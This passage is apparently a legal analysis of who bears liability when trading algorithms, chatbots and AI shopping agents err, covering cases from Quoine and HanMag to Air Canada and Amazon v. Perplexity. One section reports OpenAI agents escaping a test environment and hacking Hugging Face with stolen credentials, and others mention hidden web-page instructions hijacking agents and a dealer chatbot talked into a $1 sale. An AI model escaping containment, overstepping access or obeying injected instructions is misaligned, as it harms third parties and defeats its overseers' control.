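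The majority asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would accept such an offer, and whether he meant to profit from the mistake. Some academics had objected that no programmer can foresee a particular future error. Menon answered that knowing the type of mistake is enough. He also extended the inquiry up to the time of the sale, so that an owner who learns of a fault and leaves the program running to exploit it cannot rely on having had no such intent when it was written.

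Boonen passed this test. He had put in the fallback price because his program could not run without one, and he had lowered it first to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. The majority read his e-mail as showing that the sale had surprised him and that he had not set a trap.

The majority also held that there was no mistake about a term of the contract. Pulsar and Tomita were mistaken about whether Quoine's exchange would work properly, which in law is a mistake about the circumstances of a deal, not its terms. This alone defeated the argument that the contract was void, so the programmer test is less firmly established than many summaries of the case suggest. However, the majority did need the test to decide the argument from equity.

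### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a retired judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let the cancellation stand. He asked what a reasonable trader who knew the state of the market would have thought on seeing these trades, and concluded that the trader could only have thought a computer system had broken down. Boonen himself had reached that conclusion at 6:15 a.m.

Mance thought the majority's test left out the circumstances at the time of the deal, which normally matter most. Under that test, Quoine could win only by showing that Boonen had believed, long before the trades, that every sale at 10 bitcoin would have to be a mistake. Hardly any programmer believes that about a fallback price. Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," and that people who use them do not agree in advance to whatever results from an obvious malfunction.

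The majority worried about certainty. Mance replied that equity is flexible enough to protect an innocent third party who has bought the bitcoin in the meantime. He also did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter, because the same trades could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

### Two programmers

Suppose that Anna and Ben write trading software for the same exchange, and that each sets a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. Anna sets hers because her program needs a number to keep running if the list of offers ever empties, and she assumes that a sale at 10 would mean a wild market. Ben has noticed that the exchange buys at any price for customers who cannot repay their loans. He works out that nobody would pay 10 unless the exchange broke down, and he sets his price to profit if that happens. One night the exchange breaks down, and each program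 sells 100 ether, worth 4 bitcoin in total, for 1,000 bitcoin.

| Who made the sale | Majority's test | Mance's test |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Keeps the 1,000 bitcoin | Must give it back |
| Anna, if she hears of the breakdown that evening and lets the program run for the profit | Probably must give it back | Must give it back |
| Ben | Probably must give it back | Must give it back |

Anna also foresaw an absurd price, so a programmer does not lose the money for foresight alone. Ben probably loses it because he knew that only a mistaken buyer would pay that price and meant to take advantage. His case is uncertain because the buyers were mistaken about the exchange rather than the price, and the majority left open whether equity covers mistakes of that kind.

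The majority's rule favours programmers who don't think about what could go wrong, and it can be hard to prove what Ben was thinking unless he left old messages that reveal it. Mance's rule is easier to apply when a price is 250 times too high but harder when it is twice the usual price, and it would tempt losing traders to reopen deals. The majority's rule seems better for professional traders who agreed to irreversible orders, but it is less attractive for consumers, who did not write the software and rarely know how it sets a price.

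The majority's reasoning fits AI agents poorly because, like Murrah's in the State Farm case, it depends on a program doing only what its author wrote. Thorley wrote that the law would have to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". It is also unclear whether the provider or the user would count as an agent's programmer. If an airline's software offered a $1,400 seat for $14, a court following *Quoine* would probably look first at the user's instruction. A user who asked for a cheap flight resembles Anna, and one who told the agent to look for pricing mistakes resembles Ben. Neither test helps the user who got the $1,400 ticket, because that user's fare looked normal.

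### HanMag and the missing limit

HanMag Securities was a small South Korean firm that traded options through software licensed from another company. On 12 December 2013, before the market opened, an employee of that company entered the wrong number for calculating interest, so the days remaining were divided by zero instead of 365. HanMag's side later said the software could then no longer work out the highest price it should pay or the lowest it should accept, so it followed the latest trades and the best offers on the market.

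Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing* describes how HanMag's software offered to sell an option at 0.51 points when the firm could have sold it for 32.5. HanMag lost about 46.2 billion won, roughly $45 million. Bizhankook's *46 Billion Won Loss in 143 Seconds* reports that this took under two and a half minutes. The firm, which had a market value of about $20 million, went bankrupt.

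Most of the firms on the other side of the trades returned the money, but Cassia Capital, a Singapore company that had made about 36 billion won, did not. The state deposit insurer, acting for the bankrupt firm, sued Cassia for an initial 10 billion won.

Korea's Civil Code lets a person cancel a deal made by mistake, but not if the mistake came from gross negligence. The courts recognise an exception where the other side knew of the mistake and exploited it. The Supreme Court of Korea (2023) upheld the lower courts' finding that HanMag had been grossly negligent. A licensed firm had to check its orders before sending them, and HanMag had let an unlicensed software company enter figures that set its prices.

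The insurer therefore had to prove that Cassia had exploited the error. Cassia had placed about a hundred orders at prices that seemed unlikely to be accepted, which the insurer called predatory. The judges were not persuaded, because Cassia had submitted many of the orders before the market opened and had traded in the same way on the days before and after. It also appeared to use similar software, and many of the trades were priced close to the options' value. The court held that an unusual price does not by itself prove that the other side knew of a mistake and exploited it.

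The Korean and Singaporean judges thus reached much the same result under different laws. But the Korean test relies more on evidence other than the programmer's state of mind, such as the timing of the orders and whether the trader had behaved differently on other days. Provider logs could supply that kind of evidence about an AI agent. The Korean rule is also harsher on careless parties, since a grossly negligent party gets no relief without proving exploitation, while the Singapore majority treated carelessness only as a factor to weigh.

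The exchange also sued for 41.1 billion won that a common fund had paid to HanMag's trading partners, and the court ruled in its favor on the same day in April 2023. Until then, other firms had carried much of the loss. *Korea clearing structure in question after HanMag trading error* reports that all members of the exchange's derivatives platform lost part of their contributions to the fund, while the exchange itself paid nothing.

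### Mizuho's 610,000 shares

The Tokyo Stock Exchange had to pay Mizuho Securities over a mistaken order in 2005. On 8 December a Mizuho employee meant to sell one share in J-Com, a staffing company that had started trading that day, for ¥610,000. The employee instead entered an order to sell 610,000 shares, more than existed, for ¥1 each. The screen had displayed the warning "beyond price limit", according to Sumida's *MIZUHO Securities Co., Ltd. vs. Tōkyō Stock Exchange*. Mizuho tried to cancel within minutes, but a fault in the exchange's software blocked the cancellation.

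Mizuho had sold shares that it did not have and could not deliver. According to Euromoney's *Japan*, it paid ¥912,000 per share to get out of the sales, and InvestmentNews' *$121M award for botched transaction rocks Tokyo exchange* (2009) puts its total loss at ¥40.7 billion. Mizuho sued the exchange for ¥41.5 billion in October 2006 rather than trying to undo the trades in court. The Japan Times (2006) reported that this was the first such suit by a brokerage over share trading.

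The Tokyo District Court awarded Mizuho about ¥10.7 billion in December 2009 and found the exchange more to blame than Mizuho, according to The Japan Times (2009). The award covered only about a quarter of the loss. The exchange's rules excluded liability for anything short of gross negligence, and the judges found gross negligence only in its failure to halt trading, not in the software fault. They therefore counted only the losses after the exchange should have halted trading, about ¥15 billion, deducted 30% for Mizuho's own carelessness, and added legal costs.

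The Tokyo High Court upheld the award on 24 July 2013. Judge Kato blamed the exchange for "failing to suspend overall stock trading promptly", as quoted in The Japan Times' *TSE 11 billion fine to Mizuho upheld* (2013). Both sides tried to appeal again, but Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015) announced on 4 September 2015 that the Supreme Court had turned both down. The exchange had already paid ¥13.2 billion, including charges for delay, two weeks after the first judgment, according to Mondo Visione's *Notice Regarding Judgment in Litigation Against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2013).

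A court could apply the same calculation to an order placed by an AI agent. Suppose a user notices a wrong order after two minutes and presses the cancel button, but the provider's software does not respond. The user may have to bear the losses up to that point, and the provider most of the later losses. However, the Japanese judges could hold the exchange liable only because they found gross negligence, and a provider's terms may exclude liability in a similar way.

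### Why most errors never reach a judge

Exchanges normally settle trading errors themselves. Guidelines that American stock exchanges adopted in 2009 gave a firm 30 minutes to ask for a review of a trade as "clearly erroneous". For a stock priced above $50 in normal trading hours, the exchange could cancel the trade if its price was at least 3% away from a reference price, usually the last sale before it. The threshold was 5% for stocks between $25 and $50 and 10% for cheaper ones. It rose to 30% when an error affected more than twenty different stocks.

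Under exchange rules for cancelling mistaken trades, it doesn't matter what a programmer knew. An official compares the trade price with a reference price and usually decides the same day, before the shares have been resold many times. Every firm accepts these rules when it joins the exchange, and a firm that challenges a decision in court has little chance of winning. In 2005 the federal appeals court in New York held, in DL Capital Group v. Nasdaq, that an exchange is immune from suits over its decisions to cancel trades. Since 2013, price limits have also prevented many orders at absurd prices from being executed.

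The rules can leave a firm with large losses from its own mistake. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, whose prices had moved by 30% or more, and Knight lost over $440 million. It needed a rescue within days, but it did not ask a court to undo the trades.

*Quoine* reached a court largely because the exchange had no rule for cancelling mispriced trades that bound its customers. A trade at 250 times the market price would have exceeded every American threshold for cancellation. Card chargebacks protect shoppers in a similar way, but they depend on a bank's judgement about a complaint, not on a percentage threshold. Courts have therefore issued few judgments on erroneous trades, mostly from markets where such rules were missing or failed. These judgments probably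 overstate how often traders are held to absurd prices.

The dispute most similar to one over AI agents was between Tyndaris, an investment firm, and VWM, a company owned by the Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li. Tyndaris managed money for VWM using an AI system called K1, which read news and social media to predict share prices. VWM said that K1 lost more than $20 million in a single day in February 2018. Tyndaris sued in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM claimed about $23 million back, arguing that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. The parties appear to have settled before the trial planned for 2020, so no judge decided who is liable for an AI's bad trades. A trial might not have decided that question either, because VWM's complaint was largely about what a human salesman had said.

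### Tricking the bots

Two MIT-educated brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, made about $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023 by exploiting other people's trading bots. The bots monitored pending purchases on Ethereum, the public ledger that records trades in ether and other coins. When a bot found one, it bought the same coin first and arranged to sell it right after the pending purchase raised the price.

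Prosecutors said the brothers sent bait orders to buy rarely traded coins, and the bots bought those coins ahead of them. The brothers also ran one of the computers, called validators, that check new transactions and add them to the ledger. They sent an invalid signature that exploited a flaw in the software most validators used, which let them see the bots' orders early. They then replaced their bait purchases with sales, leaving the bots with nearly worthless coins.

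A grand jury indicted the brothers in May 2024 for a type of fraud that federal prosecutors had never charged before. After a three-week trial the jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). Prosecutors asked for a retrial to begin as early as February 2026. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), a cryptocurrency advocacy group, offered a brief supporting the brothers' request for an acquittal.

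DL News' *Court dispatch* describes a hearing where the main dispute was whether the bots had been deceived. Prosecutors argued that turning a purchase into a sale was deceptive, as was the invalid signature. The defence answered that the bait orders included no promise about the sequence of the trades.

Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she found no evidence of a material misrepresentation and noted that the brothers had not traded on a regulated market with rules against what they did. She added that she was not deciding whether their conduct was right or whether it broke a law that prosecutors had not charged. The US Supreme Court held in 1977 that prosecutors cannot appeal a judge's acquittal after a deadlocked jury, so this one will not produce an appeals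 ruling.

The decision covers only part of the problem of hijacked agents. It concerned a crime that requires proof of a lie, and it left open whether the bots' owners could sue to recover their money. The owners were also professionals whose bots profited at other traders' expense, and a jury may feel more sympathy for a shopper whose agent is hijacked. An outsider who hides a false instruction in a web page has written something untrue, so that trick could be easier to prosecute than the brothers' reshuffling of orders.

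### The dates

Trading firms began sending large numbers of computer-generated orders to American exchanges in the 1980s. The first ruling on whether a trader can undo a deal that its software made by mistake seems to have come from a Korean trial court, which had rejected HanMag's claim by 2015, the year of the first appeal. The Singapore judges believed in 2020, though, that they were the first to consider this kind of mistake in algorithmic trading.

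The highest courts of Singapore (2020) and South Korea (2023) agree that an absurd price is not enough by itself to undo a trade an algorithm made in error. If courts of any country count, the question was settled on 27 April 2023, about eight years after the first ruling. Neither decision binds courts in other countries, and the question remains open in the United States, where no appeals court appears to have ruled on it.

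## The first rulings on chatbots and AI agents, 2024 to 2026

The first well-known ruling on a chatbot was for C$812.02, whereas the trading disputes involved professionals and tens of millions of dollars. In the chatbot case and those that followed, judges had to decide who is responsible for a company's software when nobody there had approved each of its statements or choices.

### Air Canada's chatbot

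Jake Moffatt had to fly from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after his grandmother died. He asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about the airline's reduced bereavement fares. It replied that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. He paid about C$1,640 for the flights there and back and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel, as explained on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer.

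Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chat, and an Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused to refund the difference. He took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case in February 2024, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The separate-entity argument was Rivers's reading of a vaguer one, though many news reports attribute it to the airline.

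Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless false statements that cause a customer who reasonably relies on them to lose money. Air Canada gave no evidence that it had taken steps to keep the chatbot accurate. It said Moffatt should have followed the link, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is more reliable than another. The airline also cited its contract terms but did not supply the relevant ones. Rivers awarded C$650.88 plus interest and fees.

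*Moffatt* is a weak precedent. The tribunal's decisions do not bind any court. Air Canada also defended itself badly and gave Rivers no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used the chatbot weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may only have been choosing among prepared answers. The reasoning fits a case where an airline's software quotes $390 and then charges $1,400, but it does not cover a user whose own agent buys the wrong ticket.

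Reasonable reliance also limits what a customer can claim based on a chatbot's answers. In December 2023 a man talked the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, into agreeing to sell him a new Tahoe for $1. The dealer did not go through with the sale, and nobody seems to have sued. A buyer who set out to trick the software would struggle to argue that he relied on its answer.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

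China's best-known ruling on the subject went the other way. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked an AI chat app about a university's campuses and got a wrong answer. When Liang objected, the app generated text defending the answer, promising 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it proved wrong, and suggesting a lawsuit in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

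The court rejected the claim in a ruling made public in January 2026. An AI is not a person under Chinese civil law, so it could not make a binding promise. The promise could bind the developer only if it counted as the developer's own statement, and the judges found no sign that it did. The developer had not used the app to announce its commitments, and an ordinary user had no good reason to treat generated text as a commitment from the developer.

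Liang also argued that the developer was at fault for the wrong answer. The judges treated the app as a service, not a product, so the developer was liable only if it had been careless. It had displayed prominent warnings about errors and used common techniques to improve accuracy, and Liang had not shown any loss. Neither side appealed.

Differences in the facts help reconcile the two results. Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about the airline's own fares and spent money because of the reply. Liang asked a general-purpose app about a university unconnected to its developer and spent nothing. Air Canada could show no precautions, while the Chinese developer could show several. Neither ruling held the software itself legally responsible.

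### Workday and the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screened candidates through Workday's software. All of them turned him down. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in the federal trial court in San Francisco.

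American discrimination laws apply to employers and define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Workday responded to Mobley's lawsuit by arguing that it only sold a tool and that its customers decided whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, because they had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants, which employers traditionally do themselves. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which only sorts candidates by the employer's rule, and refused to draw an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers". But she rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency.

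In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told her that its software turned down about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. The case was still in the trial court in 2026. Lin's rulings don't establish that Workday discriminated against anyone, since in 2024 she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

In her ruling, the agent is Workday the company, not its software. This makes the case useful to users of AI agents, because a company that takes over a decision for its customer may have the legal duties of an agent, even if it calls its product a tool.

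### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI agent, called the Assistant, that can log in to a user's Amazon account, search for products and place orders. According to Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity declined to have the agent identify itself in the label that browsers send to websites, which would have let Amazon block it.

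PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports the timeline in Amazon's complaint. On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customer accounts, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 12 and 29 September. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser". It sued a few days later.

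Amazon argued that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's threats bullying. *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026) reports that Perplexity suspected Amazon's real objection was that shoppers would see fewer advertisements. Amazon disputed this and cited the security of customers' accounts.

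Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal Act is mostly a criminal law, but a victim can also sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorisation, or beyond what it had authorisation for,
3. and so obtained information
4. from a protected computer,
5. causing a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

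Perplexity's users had given it permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon had refused, and the parties first argued over whether the users' permission was enough. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit ruling. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), that ruling means a website may shut out an outside company even if users have shared their passwords with it, and a company that continues after a written demand to stop violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

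Judge Maxine Chesney agreed with Amazon on 9 March 2026, though Rijo (2026), in *Ninth Circuit frees Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's hacking claim*, reports that she thought it a close call. Her preliminary injunction required Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's protected systems and destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney gave Perplexity a week to ask the Ninth Circuit to intervene, and the appeals court put the order on hold just before it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The ban that many law firms wrote about in March therefore never took effect.

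### How the data travelled

The appeal depended on the first point in the list, whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see it as the user giving Perplexity a key and Perplexity then going in. According to a report of the hearing on Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker also said that the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

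The panel did not need to answer him. It worked from a description of Comet in a brief by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, with Mozilla and others. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the process:

1. The user gives an instruction to Comet, which runs on the user's own computer.
2. Comet requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
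3. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
5. Comet carries them out, so every request that Amazon receives comes from the user's computer.

On 4 August 2026 the panel vacated the injunction, holding that Amazon would probably lose because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion.

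Following the Supreme Court, the judge took "access" to mean entering a computer system. The Act punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and he read "whoever" as a person. The Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not be the one who entered. Perplexity still could be, because the legal definition of "whoever" includes companies. But only the user's computer had entered Amazon's systems, so the judge reasoned that the user had accessed them with the Assistant's help. Perplexity had not, because sending instructions to the user's computer did not count as entering Amazon's systems.

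This is a sensible reading of the word "access", though it gives little weight to who was making the choices. A user might type one sentence while Perplexity's servers work out the next twenty clicks. The panel did consider control. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the opinion as saying that the Assistant cannot "operate wholly independently", since it needs both the user's direction and the servers' instructions. But the judges did not think that sending those instructions amounted to entry.

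The table compares Comet with the software in the two cases the parties relied on, and with an agent that runs on its provider's own computers.

| Software | Who contacted the website | Did the company "access" it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures' social media service (2016) | The company's own systems | Yes, but the court assumed this without discussing it |
| BrandTotal's browser extension, which collected data Facebook had already sent to the user (2022, trial court) | The user's browser | No |
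| Perplexity's Comet (2026) | The user's browser, on instructions from Perplexity | Probably not |
| An agent that browses from its provider's computers | The provider | Open |

The last row matters because some agents work that way. For example, when OpenAI released its agent Operator in January 2025, the browser ran on OpenAI's machines. Two agents could buy the same kettle for the same person, and only one provider might be liable under the hacking law because of where its browser ran.

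Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. He worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution. California's statute defines access more broadly, but it too targets the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, so the state claim failed along with the federal one.

Amazon had argued that it would suffer lasting harm because the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery or product. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judges found this evidence weak and abstract and were not persuaded by the security concerns either. Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Amazon's argument about bad purchases is the closest the case comes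 to the dispute over the $1,400 ticket, but Amazon raised it only as a possibility and did not point to a shopper who had complained.

### What the panel left open, and Goldman's doubts

The judges deliberately kept their preliminary ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. He added that the panel was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful harm, such as negligence). A footnote preserved Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service with its users. The result might also differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for a company that exercised more control over its agent.

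The panel decided who entered a computer system, which does not settle whether the user with the $1,400 ticket agreed to the price. An airline will still be tempted to cite the ruling against that user as proof that whatever an agent does is its user's act.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomed the decision. He had called Chesney's order "shockingly poor" and thought the panel had replaced a bad precedent with a better one, although it did not overturn *Power Ventures*. EFF, whose account of the system the panel had adopted, called the decision right both legally and technically.

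Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog that published McCarthy's post, added more doubtful comments below it. He compared the case with a 2007 dispute in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce concert tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves with some continuing help from RMG, and Ticketmaster won against RMG. He asked whether, under the panel's reasoning, Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers, or whether its victory suggests that Amazon ought to beat Perplexity on some other legal theory.

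Goldman thinks the opinion encourages courts to examine what each provider does to help its users. A provider that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" would be treated as the one who acted. That could reconcile the old cases with the new one, but with inconsistent results and expensive defences.

Goldman also asked where the ruling leaves users. If they are the ones who access Amazon, Amazon might sue them. A hacking claim against a shopper using their own account looks weak because Amazon gave them the account, but a claim for breach of its terms is easier to imagine. Goldman sees a bad outcome either way. If websites can ban agents by contract, people may break rules they never thought to look up. If they can't, Amazon's clear refusal would have no legal effect.

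### Back to the trial court

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case before a larger group of its judges. It argued that the panel had failed to defer to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply *Power Ventures*, according to MLex (2026). Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026) adds that Amazon feared the ruling would "occupy the field" where there was little other case law. The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Such a refusal makes no new law about agents. Amazon then had 90 days, until 9 December, to ask the US Supreme Court to take the case, unless a justice extended the deadline.

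On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that its own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on the finding that Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's. If Amazon has evidence against that finding, it could revive its hacking claim. Constantin also says Amazon now relies on contract law. The trial court does not appear to have ruled on the new complaint by 5 December 2026.

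A contract claim would be difficult because it was the customers who agreed to Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity also agreed to them, perhaps through its own accounts, or that it caused customers to break them. But winning on the hacking law has not always protected a company for long. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ, a firm that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the hacking law in 2022, but later that year the trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

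In the same week, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, without waiting for the courts. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' passwords. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords.

### California sues OpenAI over agents that no user sent

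The panel in the Perplexity case could point to a user's instruction. No one outside OpenAI had instructed its agents when, in July 2026, they broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) puts the alleged scale at 700 agents and 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

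California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He is seeking civil penalties and wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports the claim that agents escaped containment more than 80 times. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports the accusation that OpenAI stonewalled state investigators.

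OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta's case may not settle whose act an AI agent's act legally is, although it looks ideal for that question because there is no user to blame and a California law, AB 316, already bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted on its own. His main claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers the community, and the conduct he describes is OpenAI's own decision to build and test such models without enough protection. A judge could rule for the state on that basis without deciding whether the hack was legally OpenAI's act. A lawsuit by Hugging Face for its losses would raise the issue more directly.

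Public nuisance claims are also hard to predict. A California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against lead paint manufacturers in 2017, but Oklahoma's highest court threw out the state's nuisance verdict against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson in 2021. California's courts are probably more receptive to Bonta's claim, but he still has to persuade a judge that the danger from OpenAI's testing is continuing.

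### No ruling yet on a purchase the user disowned

As of 5 December 2026, no court or tribunal appears to have published a decision on a purchase that a user rejected because an AI agent had exceeded its instructions, and no complaint making that claim seems to be public. Refunds, chargebacks and private arbitration probably resolve most such disputes before they reach a judge. The decision in *Moffatt* depended on a tribunal built for small claims and a customer who had kept a screenshot.

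Agents that could shop on ordinary websites reached the American public in January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator. Chesney's injunction in *Amazon v. Perplexity* came fourteen months later. The first ruling on a garbled telegram took about seven years, and the first on a cash machine about nine, but those rulings were about customers who had lost money. There is no equivalent ruling yet for AI agents. *Amazon v. Perplexity* moved quickly in good part because both companies had the money and the motive to fight at once.

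## Payment rules and new laws for agent purchases, 2024 to 2026

A user who finds an unwanted $1,400 ticket on a card statement will usually call the bank, not a lawyer. The bank then decides whether the customer authorised the payment, and many customers will accept its decision. In the United States, the law that applies depends on the type of card. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which date from the early years of cash machines, cover debit cards and payments from a bank account, while a different statute covers credit cards.

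### The ticket on a debit card

When a user has given an agent a debit card, Regulation E would protect the user only if someone else made the payment and the furnishing exception, for payments by people the user gave the card to, did not apply.

A court might treat the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under the hacking statute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The user would then have started the transfer, like someone who types the wrong amount into a banking app. The purchase would not be an unauthorised transfer because no other person took part in it.

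A court might instead compare the agent to a person whom the user sent shopping with the card. That person would have to be the provider, since Regulation E's definition of a person includes companies but not software. The provider had no actual authority to spend $1,400, but the user would still bear the loss, as under the other approach. The user gave the provider the card, and the exception covers people who go beyond their instructions, like the friend who withdraws $200 instead of $20.

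FBT Gibbons' argument that the user never authorised this particular charge does not avoid the exception, which depends on whether the consumer handed over the card, not whether they approved the charge. A user who takes the flight has also received a benefit, which defeats the claim even if the exception does not apply.

Regulation E also lets customers dispute an "incorrect" transfer. That right probably doesn't help here, because the bank paid exactly what the airline charged for the ticket the agent ordered.

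### If an outsider hijacked the agent

The result may change if an outsider caused the payment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance, *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), gives two similar examples. In one, a consumer shares account details with a company, and a hacker steals them from the company's computers and makes a payment. In the other, a hacker breaks into a consumer's phone and pays with its mobile wallet. The bureau treats both payments as unauthorised, although the consumer had willingly given the details to the company or the wallet provider.

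Neither example quite covers hidden instructions in a web page. Suppose hidden text makes the agent buy a $1,400 gift card and send the code to a stranger, who never sees the user's card number. If the agent is a tool, the stranger has used it much as the hacker used the phone, and the user has a good claim. If the provider counts as the person who paid, the bank can answer that the provider got the card from the user honestly, so the exception applies. Treating the agent as a tool could therefore help a user whose agent was hijacked by a stranger, but not one whose agent made its own mistake.

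| What happened | Closest existing example | Likely result on a debit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the $400 limit and buys the $1,400 ticket | A friend withdraws more than the customer allowed | User pays |
| A thief steals the card details from the provider and uses them | A hacker steals details from a company's computers | Bank refunds, within the usual limits |
| A thief takes over the user's account with the agent and orders goods | A hacker uses the wallet on a consumer's phone | Bank probably refunds |
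| Hidden text makes the agent buy a gift card for a stranger | None that fits well | Open |
| The agent pays a fake shop that never sends the goods | A shopper falls for the same fake shop | User probably pays, unless network rules provide a refund |

Carelessness does not raise a customer's liability, so a bank cannot increase it by arguing that the customer chose a badly protected agent. The bank's contract also cannot remove Regulation E's protection from customers who share their account details with someone else. According to Goodwin, a bank may restrict or forbid agents' use of its cards. It can block these payments, but if it lets one through, it cannot use a contract term to avoid the refund rules.

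### The ticket on a credit card

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z cap a credit card customer's liability for unauthorised use at $50, with no exception for customers who gave the card to someone else. Liability above that amount depends on whether the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, which the card issuer has to prove.

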